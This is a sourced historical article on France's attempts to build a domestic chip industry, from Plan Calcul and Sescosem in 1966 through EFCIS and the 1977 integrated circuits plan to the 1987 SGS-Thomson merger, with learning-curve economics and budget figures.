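# France's attempt to build a domestic chip industry under Plan Calcul

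## Why France wanted its own chips in 1966

Plan Calcul was a French state programme to create a nationally owned computer industry. President Charles de Gaulle approved it in July 1966, and it ran in two phases, 1967–1971 and 1971–1975. Its centrepiece was a new computer manufacturer, the Compagnie Internationale pour l'Informatique (CII). A smaller part of the programme, the components plan, paid for work on electronic computer parts, above all integrated circuits, or chips. The government relied for its chips on Sescosem, a semiconductor business that the electronics group Thomson-CSF formed in the late 1960s from two older French firms. Sescosem never became a strong competitor to the American chip makers, but the state kept funding chips after Plan Calcul ended. In 1987 Thomson's semiconductor business merged with the Italian firm SGS to form SGS-Thomson, now STMicroelectronics.

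### What a chip was in the 1960s

A transistor is a small piece of semiconductor, usually silicon, that works as a switch or an amplifier. Pure silicon conducts electricity badly, so manufacturers add traces of other elements. Adding arsenic makes "n-type" silicon, in which each arsenic atom brings an extra electron that is not needed for bonding and can move through the crystal. Adding boron makes "p-type" silicon, in which each boron atom has one electron too few, leaving a gap that neighbouring electrons can move into.

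A bipolar transistor has three layers, for instance p-type silicon between two n-type regions, and a small change of voltage on the middle layer changes the current flowing across all three. In a MOS (metal-oxide-semiconductor) transistor, the voltage on a metal electrode called the gate, which sits on a thin insulating layer of silica, opens or closes a channel for current in the silicon below. Bipolar transistors were faster and dominated the logic chips of the 1960s, while MOS transistors could be packed more densely and later became dominant. According to Bok and Zylbersztejn's *Les débuts du laboratoire Pierre-Aigrain* (2019), the great advantage of modern MOS logic is its low power consumption, since it uses energy only while it switches. Few people in France expected this change. Jacques Lacour, an engineer at the Grenoble centre of France's Atomic Energy Commission (CEA), recalled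 that the future of MOS was still not obvious towards the end of the 1960s (bulletin of the Commission culture des comités d'établissements ST de Crolles et du Polygone, 2006).

Until about 1960, engineers built circuits by soldering together individual transistors, resistors and capacitors. A computer needed thousands of soldered joints, and each one took labour and space and could fail. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments, an electronics firm in Dallas, saw that resistors and capacitors could be made from the same semiconductor as transistors, so a manufacturer could make a whole circuit in one piece. He applied for a patent on this integrated circuit in February 1959. Lacour's group in Grenoble first saw an American one in 1965.

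Equipment makers disliked depending on one supplier for a chip, since trouble there could stop their own production. They often wanted a second source, meaning another firm that made or sold the same chip, usually under licence from its designer. Sescosem later became a second source for Motorola's 6800 microprocessor, though this did not always involve much manufacturing. CPU Shack's *SESCOSEM and the French 6800* (2017) includes a photograph of a late-1976 chip that carries a Sescosem part number but came from Motorola.

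### Why volume matters

Chip makers process silicon in wafers, thin discs that each hold many copies of a circuit. They then cut up the wafers and discard the copies that do not work. The share that works is the yield. Suppose a wafer costs 1,000 francs to process and holds 100 chips. Each good chip costs 100 francs if 10 of them work, but about 11 francs if 90 do. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) reports that makers may discard as much as 90% of their output early in a product's life but less than 10% once they have experience, because they use what they learn from each production run to adjust the next.

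Economists describe the result with a learning curve, which relates the cost of a chip to the total number ever made. In its usual form the unit cost is

c = a × Q^(−b)

where Q is cumulative output, a is the cost of the first unit and b measures the speed of learning. Each doubling of Q multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). Irwin and Klenow estimated that costs fell by 20% on average with each doubling, which makes b about 0.32. A rival that has made eight times as many chips is three doublings ahead, and its unit cost is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51 of the latecomer's, or about half. A latecomer that matches the rival's price may lose money on every chip. If it charges more, it sells few chips and learns slowly.

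The 20% figure comes from memory chips sold between 1974 and 1992, which were not yet on the market in 1966. Estimates that cover 1966 are cruder and suggest a steeper curve. The US Department of Commerce estimated 28% for integrated circuits between 1964 and 1975, and a Federal Trade Commission study estimated 24% for digital circuits between 1964 and 1972. At those rates, the rival's unit cost in the example would be 37% or 44% of the latecomer's. Both estimates use prices in place of costs, and prices also fall when competition squeezes profit margins, so some of the apparent learning may reflect lower margins instead.

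The example also assumes that a firm learns only from its own production. Irwin and Klenow tested this on the shipments of 32 firms and found that it overstates the latecomer's disadvantage. A firm learned about a third as much from each additional chip made by another firm as from one it made itself, whether the other firm was foreign or domestic. Suppose a latecomer has made 1 million chips and its rival 8 million. If another firm's chip counts as 0.3 of a firm's own, the latecomer has an effective experience of 3.4 million chips and the rival 8.3 million. The rival's cost is then about 75% of the latecomer's instead of 51%.

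This makes a late start look less hopeless. It also weakens an argument governments often make for subsidizing a national chip firm, that its know-how will spread to other firms in the country. If know-how crosses borders just as easily, part of the subsidy helps foreign competitors. Irwin and Klenow drew no firm policy conclusion because they could not tell from their data how the knowledge spread.

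American firms had built up their volume early. *The growth and decline of the semiconductor industry within the U.K. 1950-1985* (Morris, 1994) attributes much of their success to "pump-priming" by the Department of Defense, whose contracts let them make devices in large quantities, cut unit costs and set up mass production. They also had a computer industry nearby that kept demanding better parts. Morris considers the British military market too small to have had the same effect. Texas Instruments led the world's semiconductor makers from 1957 until 1985. New firms entered mostly when the technology changed. Morris counts 26 entries into the American industry in 1959–63 and 31 in 1968–72, but only 7 in 1964–67.

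### From the Bull affair to Plan Calcul

The events that led to Plan Calcul concerned computers rather than chips. Compagnie des Machines Bull was the largest French computer maker and came second to IBM in the French market. Mounier-Kuhn (1995), in *Un exportateur dynamique mais vulnérable*, writes that Bull invested unwisely in conventional punched-card equipment during the 1950s and was set back in 1960 by competitors' small business computers. It also leased out its machines, so it had to pay to build them at once but collected the money over years, and it could no longer afford to do this. In 1964 the American company General Electric took over Bull and dropped two of its computers from the range.

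After the "Bull affair", American companies controlled the two largest computer suppliers in France. IBM was by far the stronger, and in 1971 it still had more than half of the market in almost every European country.

The American government refused to license the export of a Control Data 6600, the most powerful computer of its day, to the CEA. The CEA wanted the machine for nuclear weapons research, and Washington did not want to help France develop a hydrogen bomb. The American press reported the refusal in May 1966, two months before de Gaulle approved Plan Calcul.

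Bull's sale was a commercial defeat that more capital might have prevented. More capital would not have overcome the licence refusal, because France had the money for the computer and still could not buy it. A French computer full of American chips would still depend on American export licences. Morris, with Britain in mind, argues that a country without its own semiconductor makers is at the mercy of suppliers who can withhold parts or dictate prices. Cheap imports do not remove that dependence. The learning curve therefore does not show whether France was right to want its own chips, though it does give an idea of what independence would cost.

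An official report of 13 July 1966 set out the plan, and de Gaulle's inner council made its decisions on the country's advanced industries six days later. The government created the Délégation à l'informatique, an office that answered to the prime minister, and appointed Robert Galley from the CEA to run it. Denis Randet, LETI's director in the 1990s, wrote in *La gestion de la dualité militaire/civil* (1998) that the plan was both civil and military by nature.

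CII was founded in December 1966 to make computers for business and science. Its first machines were made under licence from an American company, Scientific Data Systems, even though the programme aimed at national independence. Peripherals, such as printers and storage devices, had their own part of the plan and their own national champion, SPERAC, which did not last long according to Mounier-Kuhn's *Les périphériques, un objet central*. The state also founded a computer science research institute, IRIA, in 1967, the same year the CEA turned its Grenoble electronics work into the laboratory LETI. The components plan supported semiconductor factories and research.

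The French government spent more than 100 million dollars on Plan Calcul in its first five years, and in 1971 it planned to spend even more over the next five.

The article *Plan Calcul* (2022), a history based on the programme's archives, argues that the government had wanted to avoid an "arsenal" system but ended up with one, acting as the programme's funder, entrepreneur and client. This description fits CII much better than the chip makers, because government offices gave preference to CII's computers, while component firms had to find most of their customers on the open market. In Morris's account, large orders had brought costs down in the United States. France offered its component makers development money but no comparable promise of orders.

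### The French component makers before the merger

Sesco, the Société européenne de semi-conducteurs, was one of the two firms on which France would build its national chip maker. It was a joint venture between Thomson and General Electric, the American company that also bought Bull. INA's television report *L'usine de la SESCO à Aix-en-Provence* (April 1964) describes its Aix factory, which had opened at the start of 1962. Two years later the factory employed more than 400 people, most of them young women on assembly work, and made over 15 million parts a year, including transistors for portable radios.

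The reporter also mentioned integrated circuits from Sesco's technical centre, describing "real computers" on a disc of silicon the size of a 20-centime coin. The coin was a little under an inch across, about the size of a wafer at the time, so the disc was probably a wafer holding many simple circuits. Even so, Sesco had integrated circuits in development a year before Lacour's group in Grenoble saw an American one.

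Cosem belonged to CSF, the electronics company that later merged with Thomson's electronics business. CSF had been in the field longer. According to Bok and Zylbersztejn, its head, Maurice Ponte, brought in the physicist Claude Dugas in 1952 to run a semiconductor laboratory. Cosem made its transistors and diodes (parts that let current through in only one direction) at Saint-Égrève, near Grenoble. According to a collector's blog post, *SESCOSEM Gold Bonded Germanium Diode* (2026), by 1964 the factory made many millions of parts a year and employed 1,500 people, which would make it far larger than Sesco's plant at Aix. One version of the post dates the factory to 1950 and another to 1955. The later date is more consistent with a laboratory that started in 1952.

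Foreign groups also made semiconductors in France. Texas Instruments opened a factory at Villeneuve-Loubet, near Nice, in 1964, with IBM's French subsidiary as its main customer. By buying there, IBM avoided a 21% customs duty on American parts. La Radiotechnique, a long-established French electronics company, belonged to Philips of the Netherlands. Cosem also had some success selling to IBM. ibm-1401.info's *firms that manufactured transistors for the IBM 1401* documents both Cosem and Radiotechnique transistors in old IBM equipment. INA's historical commentary on the Sesco film, however, describes Sesco as one of the few French manufacturers in a market that North American companies dominated.

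French firms could therefore make components by the million, and to a standard that IBM accepted. But most of these were single transistors and diodes, and experience with one product may be of limited use for the next. Irwin and Klenow found only weak learning effects even between successive generations of memory chips, which have far more in common than a radio transistor and an integrated circuit. Sesco and Cosem also split the limited volume between them. If they had made equal numbers of a chip, a merger would have doubled the experience available to the joint firm. On the 20% curve, that would have cut the unit cost by a fifth, but only if the engineers at Aix and Saint-Égrève shared what they knew.

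## The components plan and Sescosem, 1967–1975

Pellenc and Houdet (1969) wrote in *Recherche scientifique*, a budget report for the French Senate, that electronics firms without their own source of components would have only an apparent and precarious independence. They also expected the computer and component industries to help each other, since computer makers were essential customers for component makers. The plan therefore needed a French chip maker that could supply CII, and CII had to be large enough to give it sufficient orders.

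### What the state paid for

Under the components plan, the state supported Sescosem through study contracts, which paid for research and development, not finished chips. The Senate report *Énergie atomique et recherche scientifique* (Chauty, 1969) put these contracts at 20 million francs a year for five years, or about 4 million dollars a year before the franc's devaluation in August 1969. The money came from the prime minister's budget until 1969, when the government moved it to the new Ministry of Industrial and Scientific Development.

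The Senate's reports give a separate figure for components in three of the plan's years:

| Year | Components (million francs) | Whole of Plan Calcul (million francs) |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 21.1 | 180 |
| 1970 | 20 or 25 | 166 |
| 1971 | 22, including memories | 217 |

The first two rows come from Pellenc and Houdet, and the third comes from Chauty (1970), *Recherche scientifique, énergie atomique et informatique*. All the sums are ceilings on what the government could commit, so actual payments may have differed. The 1970 figure is uncertain because the sources disagree about another 5 million francs. Verillon (1969), in *Recherche scientifique et technique*, lists it under components within CII's own contract, while Pellenc and Houdet assign it to a range of computers.

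If the lower figure for 1970 is right, components received 63 million francs over the three years, or about 11% of the plan's budget. Most of this went to Sescosem. Verillon wrote that most of the 20 million for 1970 was for the Compagnie générale des semi-conducteurs, apparently the full name of Cosem. If so, Sescosem inherited a contract the state had signed with Cosem, one of the two firms that formed it.

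The later years are harder to reconstruct. *Recherche scientifique, énergie atomique et informatique* (Chauty, 1972) reported 222 million francs for all Plan Calcul contracts with industry in 1973, of which CII received 154 million. Components therefore received at most 68 million, and probably much less, because other parts of the plan also needed money.

There is no reliable total for what France spent on chips in these years. The 100 million francs in study contracts is the amount committed, which may differ from the amount spent. The 460 million francs usually quoted for Plan Calcul covers the whole plan, mostly computers. Other public bodies also paid for component work outside the plan. The space agency CNES, for example, helped manufacturers set up production lines for highly reliable parts. According to Randet, the defence, industry and research ministries all supported LETI's work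 on memories and logic circuits. Pellenc and Houdet complained that France spread its research money across so many budgets that nobody could see the whole, and that the coordinated budget excluded defence research.

### Sescosem's chips

Histories date the merger that formed Sescosem to either 1968 or 1969, and the Senate reports suggest that the dates differ because the merger happened in stages. Thomson's merger with CSF brought Sesco and Cosem under one owner, and by December 1968 Sescosem was producing chips under its new name. In November 1969 Chauty wrote that the Sescosem merger was now technically, industrially and commercially complete.

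Sescosem's main computer chips belonged to a bipolar family called transistor-transistor logic, or TTL. A typical TTL chip of the time held only a few logic gates, the small circuits that combine signals by rules such as "and" and "or", so a large computer needed thousands of chips. Sescosem had developed seven slow types by the end of 1968. Pellenc and Houdet expected it to finish seven fast types and three memory circuits by the end of 1969.

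The company made about 60,000 integrated circuits in 1968 and expected to make about a million in 1969. On the 20% learning curve, that would have cut the cost of a chip by about 60%. But Sescosem had to divide its million chips among many types, and with fourteen in production it would have made only about 70,000 of each. The state's study contract was large for this output, at about 20 francs per chip expected in 1969.

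Both Senate reports from November 1969 describe Sescosem as the second-largest European firm in its sector, just behind Philips. The wording is nearly identical, so the claim probably came from the same government briefing. The ranking more likely reflected the millions of transistors and diodes that Sesco and Cosem already made than the firm's integrated circuits, since it had made only 60,000 of those the year before. If the ranking left out American companies' European factories, such as the one Texas Instruments had near Nice, it is also a poor measure of competition within Europe.

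Sescosem also had a small MOS line. J.P. Moreau recalled in the bulletin of the Commission culture des comités d'établissements ST de Crolles et du Polygone that the line moved from a laboratory in Puteaux, near Paris, to Saint-Égrève in 1969. Its task was to make special circuits for a new military encryption system. The factory also made a few standard chips, mainly counters and read-only memories, which hold data that the user cannot change. Moreau described the sales as negligible, the resources as modest and the marketing as non-existent. He credited what progress the line made almost entirely to the engineers' persistence.

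The neglect of MOS technology was a mistake in hindsight, but easier to defend in 1969, when computer makers wanted bipolar chips. Sescosem later sold a MOS microprocessor, the 6800, as a second source for Motorola, which had designed it.

### The failed bet on magnetic memories

The components plan also included core memory, which most computers of the 1960s used to hold their working data. It consisted of tiny magnetic rings threaded on wires. Each ring stored one bit, a 0 or a 1, according to the direction of its magnetism. Cofelec and La Radiotechnique finished developing core memories for the first two of CII's new machines by the end of 1968.

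French researchers also tried to develop faster magnetic memories, and Randet considered this the main failure of the period. He explained that research topics came from the United States, where laboratories had far more money, so the French had to choose a few and gamble on them. American organisations had spent fortunes on fast magnetic memories, while the French lost much less, in proportion to their smaller budgets.

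Semiconductor chips replaced magnetic cores as the main memory of computers during the 1970s, so a technical success with magnetic memories would probably have had a short commercial life. The failure of the magnetic memory work also does little to explain Sescosem's difficulties, because the company's business was semiconductors. Randet weighed the failure against the decision to bet most heavily on MOS, which he thought rather visionary for France in the 1960s. He wrote this as director of LETI, which had been one of the decision's main beneficiaries.

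### CII as a customer

In 1969, Chauty expected that Sescosem and La Radiotechnique would soon be able to meet most of CII's demand for components, and that Cofelec and La Radiotechnique would supply about 70% of its magnetic cores. Most of the parts in CII's computers would then come from factories in France, although La Radiotechnique, which would provide part of this "autonomous" supply, was Dutch-owned. These forecasts cover what the suppliers could deliver and do not show what CII later bought.

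Many of CII's computers were not French designs either. Between 1968 and November 1970, the company built or started about 560 machines. Only 105 were Iris 50s and Iris 80s, the main civilian computers it developed under the plan. Nearly all the others belonged to ranges made under American licence. CII even postponed one of its own designs because it would have competed with a licensed model. The American computers were presumably designed around American chips, so a French supplier would have had to copy those chips or persuade CII to change the design.

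CII's production was also small. In late 1970 its Toulouse factory made about 26 machines a month, 16 of them the smallest model. If the average machine contained 3,000 chips, which is probably high for such a mix, CII would have needed about 940,000 chips a year, slightly less than Sescosem alone had expected to make in 1969. Even supplying all of CII's chips would have given Sescosem little room to grow.

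Chauty put CII's share of the French computer market at nearly 7% in 1970, compared with 33% for Honeywell Bull and more than 50% for IBM. Other measures put CII's share higher, such as 12% in Pellenc and Houdet's count of the machines installed at the start of 1968. On any of these measures, companies outside the plan accounted for most of the French demand for computer chips. IBM had bought some parts from French firms, but it also made its own components in France, so much of its demand was probably closed to Sescosem.

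### The argument over Bull

Mounier-Kuhn argued in 1994 that excluding Bull from Plan Calcul contradicted the aim of building a components industry. French chip makers needed a large domestic customer, and the plan supported the smaller of the two available.

According to Chauty's 1970 report, Bull-General Electric had sales of 751 million francs, against 375 million for CII. Bull-General Electric also had 23 foreign subsidiaries and sold French products in more than 50 countries. If it had bought the same chips as CII, in proportion to its sales, Sescosem would have had three times as much business from the two companies as from CII alone. With the 20% learning curve, tripling cumulative output lowers unit cost by about 30%.

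The government excluded Bull because General Electric controlled it. Aid to Bull would have strengthened an American company, and managers in the United States could have overruled any French plan for its products. In 1970 another American company, Honeywell, took over General Electric's computer business, including Bull, the largest computer maker with French roots. The French government wanted control over its computers, so the fact that two American firms could change Bull's ownership was a good reason to build up CII instead.

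That reason was weaker for chips. Sescosem could be a French chip maker without French-owned customers, and Cosem had already sold transistors to IBM. The government could have offered Bull public orders on condition that it bought French chips. The government had also been willing to build its chip industry partly on Sesco, which had started as a joint venture with General Electric.

Bull might still have bought its chips elsewhere. Texas Instruments could supply it duty-free from the factory near Nice and had far more experience making chips. Under a purchase agreement, Bull would have had to pay more for French chips, at least at first, and General Electric would have wanted something in return. Mounier-Kuhn's argument is therefore a strong criticism of the plan's logic, since national ownership of the computer maker deprived the chip maker of much of its possible market, but it is less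 certain that including Bull would have made Sescosem competitive. CII held talks with Bull-General Electric, but they had failed by November 1970, which Chauty regretted.

### Other explanations for Sescosem's weakness

The small market probably explains more than anything else, but historians and participants have offered other reasons too.

One view is that the state spent too little. Chauty estimated in 1969 that the state paid for about 2.6 billion francs of research in French industry. Aerospace received 69% of this and electronics barely 10%, or about 260 million francs. The Sescosem contract was worth less than a tenth of the electronics share. But the contract survived a period of austerity. Figures in Coudé du Foresto and Houdet's *Recherche scientifique* (1971) imply that the state's planned research funding fell by 12% in real terms between 1968 and 1970, while the budget for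 components hardly changed.

The purpose of the funding mattered at least as much as the amount. A study contract could pay engineers to develop a new chip, but it did not cover a larger factory or the losses on early production. More funding of this kind would have given Sescosem more designs to sell without making any of them cheaper to produce.

Thomson-CSF would have had to pay for that expansion, and critics accused it of being unwilling to risk its own capital. Moreau's account of the MOS line fits this criticism, as does Randet's remark that French manufacturers still relied on the state for their chip ambitions after 1975. But Moreau and Randet were both close to the research side, and researchers often think industry invests too little in their work.

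Thomson-CSF had also taken the lead in CII, another expensive business. Customers rented about 20% of CII's computers by value in 1970, and Chauty expected this to reach 60–70% within a few years. A rented machine took four or five years to pay for itself, so the group had to finance CII's rentals while Sescosem needed new equipment. Thomson-CSF also had reason to be cautious about chips, because it could expect to sell them at a loss until it caught up with its rivals. Its reluctance to invest may therefore have been partly a result of the small market.

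State orders could have enlarged the market. At the start of 1970, government departments and nationalised companies held 43% of the computers in France by value. Government offices favoured CII but did not extend that preference to Sescosem, whose chips reached the state mostly inside CII's machines. The encryption circuits were an exception, because the armed forces needed the chips themselves. But these were special circuits for one system, and they did not bring Sescosem the long production runs that American military orders had given its competitors. A purchase guarantee would have helped only if it had covered standard chips in large numbers.

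Dependence on American licences was widespread. Verillon's figures show that French electrical and electronics firms paid 74 million francs abroad for patents and licences in 1967 and earned only 11 million from their own. The United States accounted for 44 million of the 64 million deficit. These figures cover the whole sector, from electric motors to television sets, so they are weak evidence about Sescosem in particular. A licence can also be a good bargain for a latecomer, because it saves the cost of developing a product that already has customers. However, the original maker has usually had time to cut its production costs. Licences made France less independent than the plan intended, but it is hard to show that they made Sescosem less competitive than it would have been with its own designs.

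The collapse in the price of standard bipolar logic chips in the early 1970s hurt Sescosem because the company had concentrated on them. Large American firms faced the same falling prices, but they had made many more chips and could produce them more cheaply. The collapse can explain why Sescosem's position worsened after 1970, but not why the company was already so far behind.

### After Plan Calcul

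The government ended Plan Calcul in 1975 and let CII merge with Honeywell Bull, the company it had shut out nine years earlier. By then the components plan had ended, without ever having had Bull's orders. Randet wrote that neither CII nor the merged company was ever strong enough to drive the development of the French components industry.

Sescosem remained part of Thomson-CSF and kept its factory at Saint-Égrève. LETI, across the river Isère, offered to work with Sescosem on MOS chips in the early 1970s but found it unenthusiastic. LETI's parent, the CEA, then founded its own chip company, EFCIS, in 1972. Thomson later bought EFCIS and moved many of the Saint-Égrève teams there.

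## From EFCIS to SGS-Thomson, 1972–1987

The laboratory that became LETI originally built instruments for physicists, chemists and nuclear researchers. After Jacques Lacour saw the American integrated circuit in 1965, he urged his superior, Michel Cordelle, to make electronics a research subject in its own right. The group bought furnaces for adding impurities to silicon and built its first MOS transistor in 120 square metres of ordinary laboratory space. Lacour later admitted that he had been absolutely convinced without any very serious reason, in the bulletin of the Commission culture des comités d'établissements ST de Crolles et du Polygone.

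By 1967, when the group became LETI, it had about 300 researchers. In 1970 LETI decided to work only on MOS and chose the easiest version, p-channel, in which holes (missing electrons) carry the current. N-channel MOS is faster because electrons move through silicon more easily than holes do, but it was harder to make.

Michel Montier, who wrote EFCIS's technical history for the same bulletin, gave two reasons for preferring MOS to bipolar chips. MOS needed only five masking steps, in which the factory transfers a pattern onto the wafer, and its components took up less area. Both improve the yield. In the simplest model,

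yield = e^(−nAD)

where n is the number of masking steps, A is the area of the chip and D is the average number of fatal defects per unit of area at each step. If nAD is 1.39, the yield is 25%. Halving the area raises it to 50%, and the wafer also holds twice as many chips, so it gives four times as many good ones for the same processing cost. Montier used the same factor of four as a rule of thumb. The advantage depended on keeping D low, however, and EFCIS struggled with defects and unstable switching voltages until 1976.

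### A company for custom circuits

Microelectronics was not part of the CEA's nuclear mission, so LETI could justify the work only by helping French industry. At the end of the 1960s it began looking for an industrial partner. Lacour thought that LETI could offer a maker of standard chips nothing but its technology, so he proposed custom circuits instead. With the Ministry of Industry's backing, his group met all the large French companies that made integrated circuits or might use them, but the companies gave only polite encouragement and no money.

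Sescosem's reasons are not known, but the proposal had obvious drawbacks. A custom circuit has only one customer, so sales of a few thousand copies may have to cover the whole cost of the design. Lacour also recalled that INSEE, the national statistics office, had surveyed the market for custom circuits and concluded that it did not exist and never would. His memory, more than thirty years later, is the only evidence for this survey. If he remembered correctly, INSEE was probably asking companies about a product that few of them had had the chance to buy.

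Custom circuits gave a latecomer one advantage. American companies could not already be mass-producing a chip that a French customer had yet to specify, so EFCIS would not have to match the price of an identical product. It would still have less experience than they did of making MOS chips in general. On a tour of the United States, Lacour and Cordelle found one company, AMI, that was relying entirely on custom circuits, and they used its example to win over the CEA's management.

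EFCIS began in August 1972 with a capital of one million francs, all from the CEA. About fifty people left LETI to join it, taking their manufacturing processes and mask-making equipment with them. The initial capital was a twentieth of what the state committed to Sescosem each year under the components plan, but it understates the cost because the CEA also supplied the equipment, let EFCIS use LETI's pilot line, and kept the company going for several years with new capital and long-term loans.

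The first industrial circuits, for the French company SAGEM, had about 800 transistors each. LETI had started designing them in 1970 with almost no software, and engineers checked the layouts by hand. According to the designer Michel Vergniault, the circuits reached production after three years and probably ten revisions. Other early customers came from defence and space. EFCIS also made a chip for a particle detector at CERN, the European physics laboratory. Montier put that contract at 80 million francs for a few thousand chips, which is hard to believe because each chip would have cost well over 10,000 francs and the contract would have been worth more than twice the company's 1978 sales.

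By early 1980 EFCIS was selling about 60 million francs' worth of custom circuits a year, according to L'Onde électrique (1980), a French engineering journal. That equals about 8% of the French market for integrated circuits in 1978. There was therefore a market for custom circuits, although part of the demand came from Thomson and the state, which had their own reasons to buy from EFCIS.

### Thomson changes its mind

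In late 1976 Pierre Mestre, who ran Thomson-CSF's components business, told Sescosem's managers that every 100 francs of integrated circuit sales cost the company 200. He raised the possibility of giving up digital bipolar chips, Sescosem's main product for computers. In February 1977 the company announced 125 redundancies at Saint-Égrève.

By then Thomson was negotiating to buy a stake in EFCIS. J.P. Moreau doubted that Thomson was acting on any long-term vision. He thought it more likely that government departments had pushed the company to buy while they prepared a new plan for chips, because it completed the purchase only after the state had signed the plan and promised the subsidies.

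Participants disagree about how quickly Thomson took control. Lacour remembered purchases in 1976, 1978 and 1980, and said the last gave Thomson the whole company. Montier also dated the first 35% to 1976, but said Thomson reached only 65% in July 1981. Moreau dated the start of talks to May 1976 and the 35% stake to 1978, followed by 50% in 1980, 65% in June 1981 and full ownership in 1983.

Two of these dates conflict with documents from the time. In March 1980 *L'Onde électrique* reported that Thomson-CSF and the CEA had owned EFCIS equally since the end of 1978, so Moreau's date for the 50% stake is too late. EFCIS also changed its chairman in December 1978, which fits the earlier date. Lacour's date for full ownership is too early, because *Governments and Microelectronics* (de Vos, 1983), based mainly on interviews from autumn 1981, still describes EFCIS as partly owned by a government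 laboratory. Thomson-CSF most likely owned 35% by early 1978, 50% at the end of that year, 65% in mid-1981 and 100% in 1983.

Thomson began moving its MOS work from Saint-Égrève to EFCIS in 1978. Moreau believed management had lost confidence in the Saint-Égrève engineers, even though they had developed much of the newer MOS technology that Thomson now handed to others.

### The 1977 integrated circuits plan

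De Vos writes that by 1975 the main French chip maker was so weak that CII had to design its computers around parts from Texas Instruments. Plan Calcul was meant to end this dependence. In 1977 the government adopted a separate plan for integrated circuits, which aimed to improve French production, acquire current American technology, catch up with other countries by 1983 and encourage French companies to use more chips.

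The budget was 120 million francs a year for five years at 1977 prices, according to a November 1979 report by the French Senate. A minister gave the same total of 600 million francs in the British parliament (Hansard, 1978). De Vos gives 130 million Canadian dollars a year, but this is apparently the five-year total, since it equalled about 600 million francs at 1977 exchange rates.

The plan was much larger than the 20 million francs a year that Sescosem had received under Plan Calcul. Prices had roughly doubled since 1969, so in real terms it was worth about three times as much. But the government divided the money among five groups:

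| Group | Main chips | Source of technology |
|---|---|---|
| Thomson (Sescosem) | Bipolar chips for continuously varying signals | Its own work, with help from Motorola |
| La Radiotechnique | Fast bipolar chips | Its owner, Philips |
| EFCIS | MOS | LETI and Motorola |
| Eurotechnique | Standard n-channel MOS | National Semiconductor |
| Matra-Harris (MHS) | CMOS, which pairs n-channel and p-channel transistors to save power | Harris |

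An equal split would have given each group 24 million francs a year, little more than Sescosem's old contract and worth much less after inflation. But L'Onde électrique reported that EFCIS's growth contract with the state provided 670 million francs over five years. The state gave 220 million for research and development, the parent companies were to pay another 220 million, and EFCIS would find the rest, partly from its own earnings. If the CEA paid half of the parents' share, about half of the 670 million was public money.

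In return, EFCIS was to raise its sales from 31 million francs in 1978 to 300 million in 1982 and increase its production seventeenfold. Meeting both targets would have meant about 40% less revenue per chip, so the planners evidently expected prices to keep dropping. EFCIS's sales had already reached about 100 million francs a year by early 1980, although some of this growth may have come from work Thomson had moved there.

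The plan also changed what EFCIS sold. Custom circuits were to fall from 60% of its revenue in 1980 to 35% by 1982, while standard chips rose from 30% to 50%. Its managers kept the custom business partly to fill the factory when demand for standard chips was weak. Standard chips allowed larger production runs but put EFCIS in direct competition with the American and Japanese companies it had avoided by making custom circuits.

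France started from a very low position. The Sénat put French companies' share of the world market for integrated circuits at 0.8%, against 68% for American and 26% for Japanese firms. The largest French producer ranked fortieth. At home, three French companies supplied less than a quarter of a market worth 720 million francs. De Vos, citing industry sources, writes that chips made in France met 60–70% of French demand by 1980. Both figures can be correct if De Vos includes chips from foreign-owned factories, such as those of Texas Instruments and Philips.

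The state eventually planned to support the chip makers through its own purchases, which it had hardly done under Plan Calcul. De Vos reports that the post and telecommunications ministry expected to buy semiconductors worth 330 million Canadian dollars from the five groups by 1985.

### What the American partners supplied

Motorola gave EFCIS access to its n-channel products and processes, helped it move to mass production and advised it on investment. EFCIS could then sell Motorola's 6800 microprocessor with about thirty related chips, and it expected to add the more powerful 68000 in 1981. EFCIS would have needed years to develop an equivalent range alone, and customers might not have wanted to rewrite their software for an unfamiliar French processor.

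Eurotechnique relied even more on its partner. Saint-Gobain, a glass and materials group that wanted to diversify into electronics, signed an agreement with National Semiconductor in April 1979 and built a factory at Rousset, near Aix-en-Provence. INA's television report *Eurotechnique à Rousset* (1980) shows that most of the production staff and managers had trained in the United States. The company planned to process about 50,000 wafers a month and export 60% of its output. It hoped to have 600 employees and sales of about 400 million francs in 1984. Matra, a defence and space company, set up its joint venture with Harris in Nantes.

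Saint-Gobain and Matra held the majority of the shares but did not control the technology. De Vos found that the companies other than EFCIS seemed wholly dependent on imported MOS technology. If Washington restricted exports, a factory that had already learned to make a chip could probably keep making it, so local production was safer than importing finished chips. But the factory would need its American partner again for the next generation. The American partner also chose what to design and could sell a new chip while prices were high, before a French second source was ready.

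EFCIS had a better chance of becoming independent. It planned to use a Motorola process with 3–4 micrometre features in 1981 and its own 2–3 micrometre process in 1982. LETI was already working on the generation after that.

The three MOS companies also had to build up experience separately, although concentrating production in one company would have moved it along the learning curve faster. French critics cited by de Vos attacked the government for wasting money and failing to coordinate its departments. They wanted the state to intervene more, with a single strategy for the whole industry.

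### Nationalisation and merger

François Mitterrand was elected in May 1981, and his government nationalised Thomson and Saint-Gobain in early 1982. American partners worried that bureaucracy would paralyse the state-owned companies. In 1983 Thomson bought Eurotechnique and the remaining shares in EFCIS, becoming the national champion for chips again, as it had been in 1969. Matra-Harris stayed independent as a smaller specialist.

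Thomson was still a small chipmaker. Dataquest's *Industry and Technology Overview* (1986) ranked it eighteenth in the world in 1985, with semiconductor revenue of 324 million dollars, while NEC, the leader, had six times as much. The rise from fortieth place in the Senate's report is smaller than it looks, because that ranking covered only integrated circuits, while Dataquest also counted single transistors and diodes.

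SGS, the chip maker owned by the Italian state, was twentieth on Dataquest's list with 300 million dollars. Together, SGS and Thomson would have ranked twelfth on the list and second among European companies, after Philips. Tech Monitor, a trade news service, gave the same rankings during the merger talks and described their products as largely complementary. The companies were already working together on memory chips, and Thomson had recently bought Mostek, an American memory maker in serious trouble.

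The two governments agreed to the merger in 1987, and Pasquale Pistorio, the head of SGS, took charge. According to the company history *STMicroelectronics NV*, the two businesses had combined losses of more than $200 million on revenue of $850 million. They owed about $630 million, and most of their 22 factories were badly out of date. SGS-Thomson soon closed one plant in Malaysia and one in Singapore, and Tech Monitor expected SGS's factory in Arizona to close too.

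In 1988 the shareholders contributed $100 million in new capital. Moreau thought the company needed both this money and the merger to take off at last. That September, Venegoni's *Tra Sgs e Thomson un matrimonio riuscito* (1988) reported that SGS-Thomson had returned to profit, with sales of about $1 billion, and ranked thirteenth in the world. But according to the company history, the losses continued for two years after the merger.

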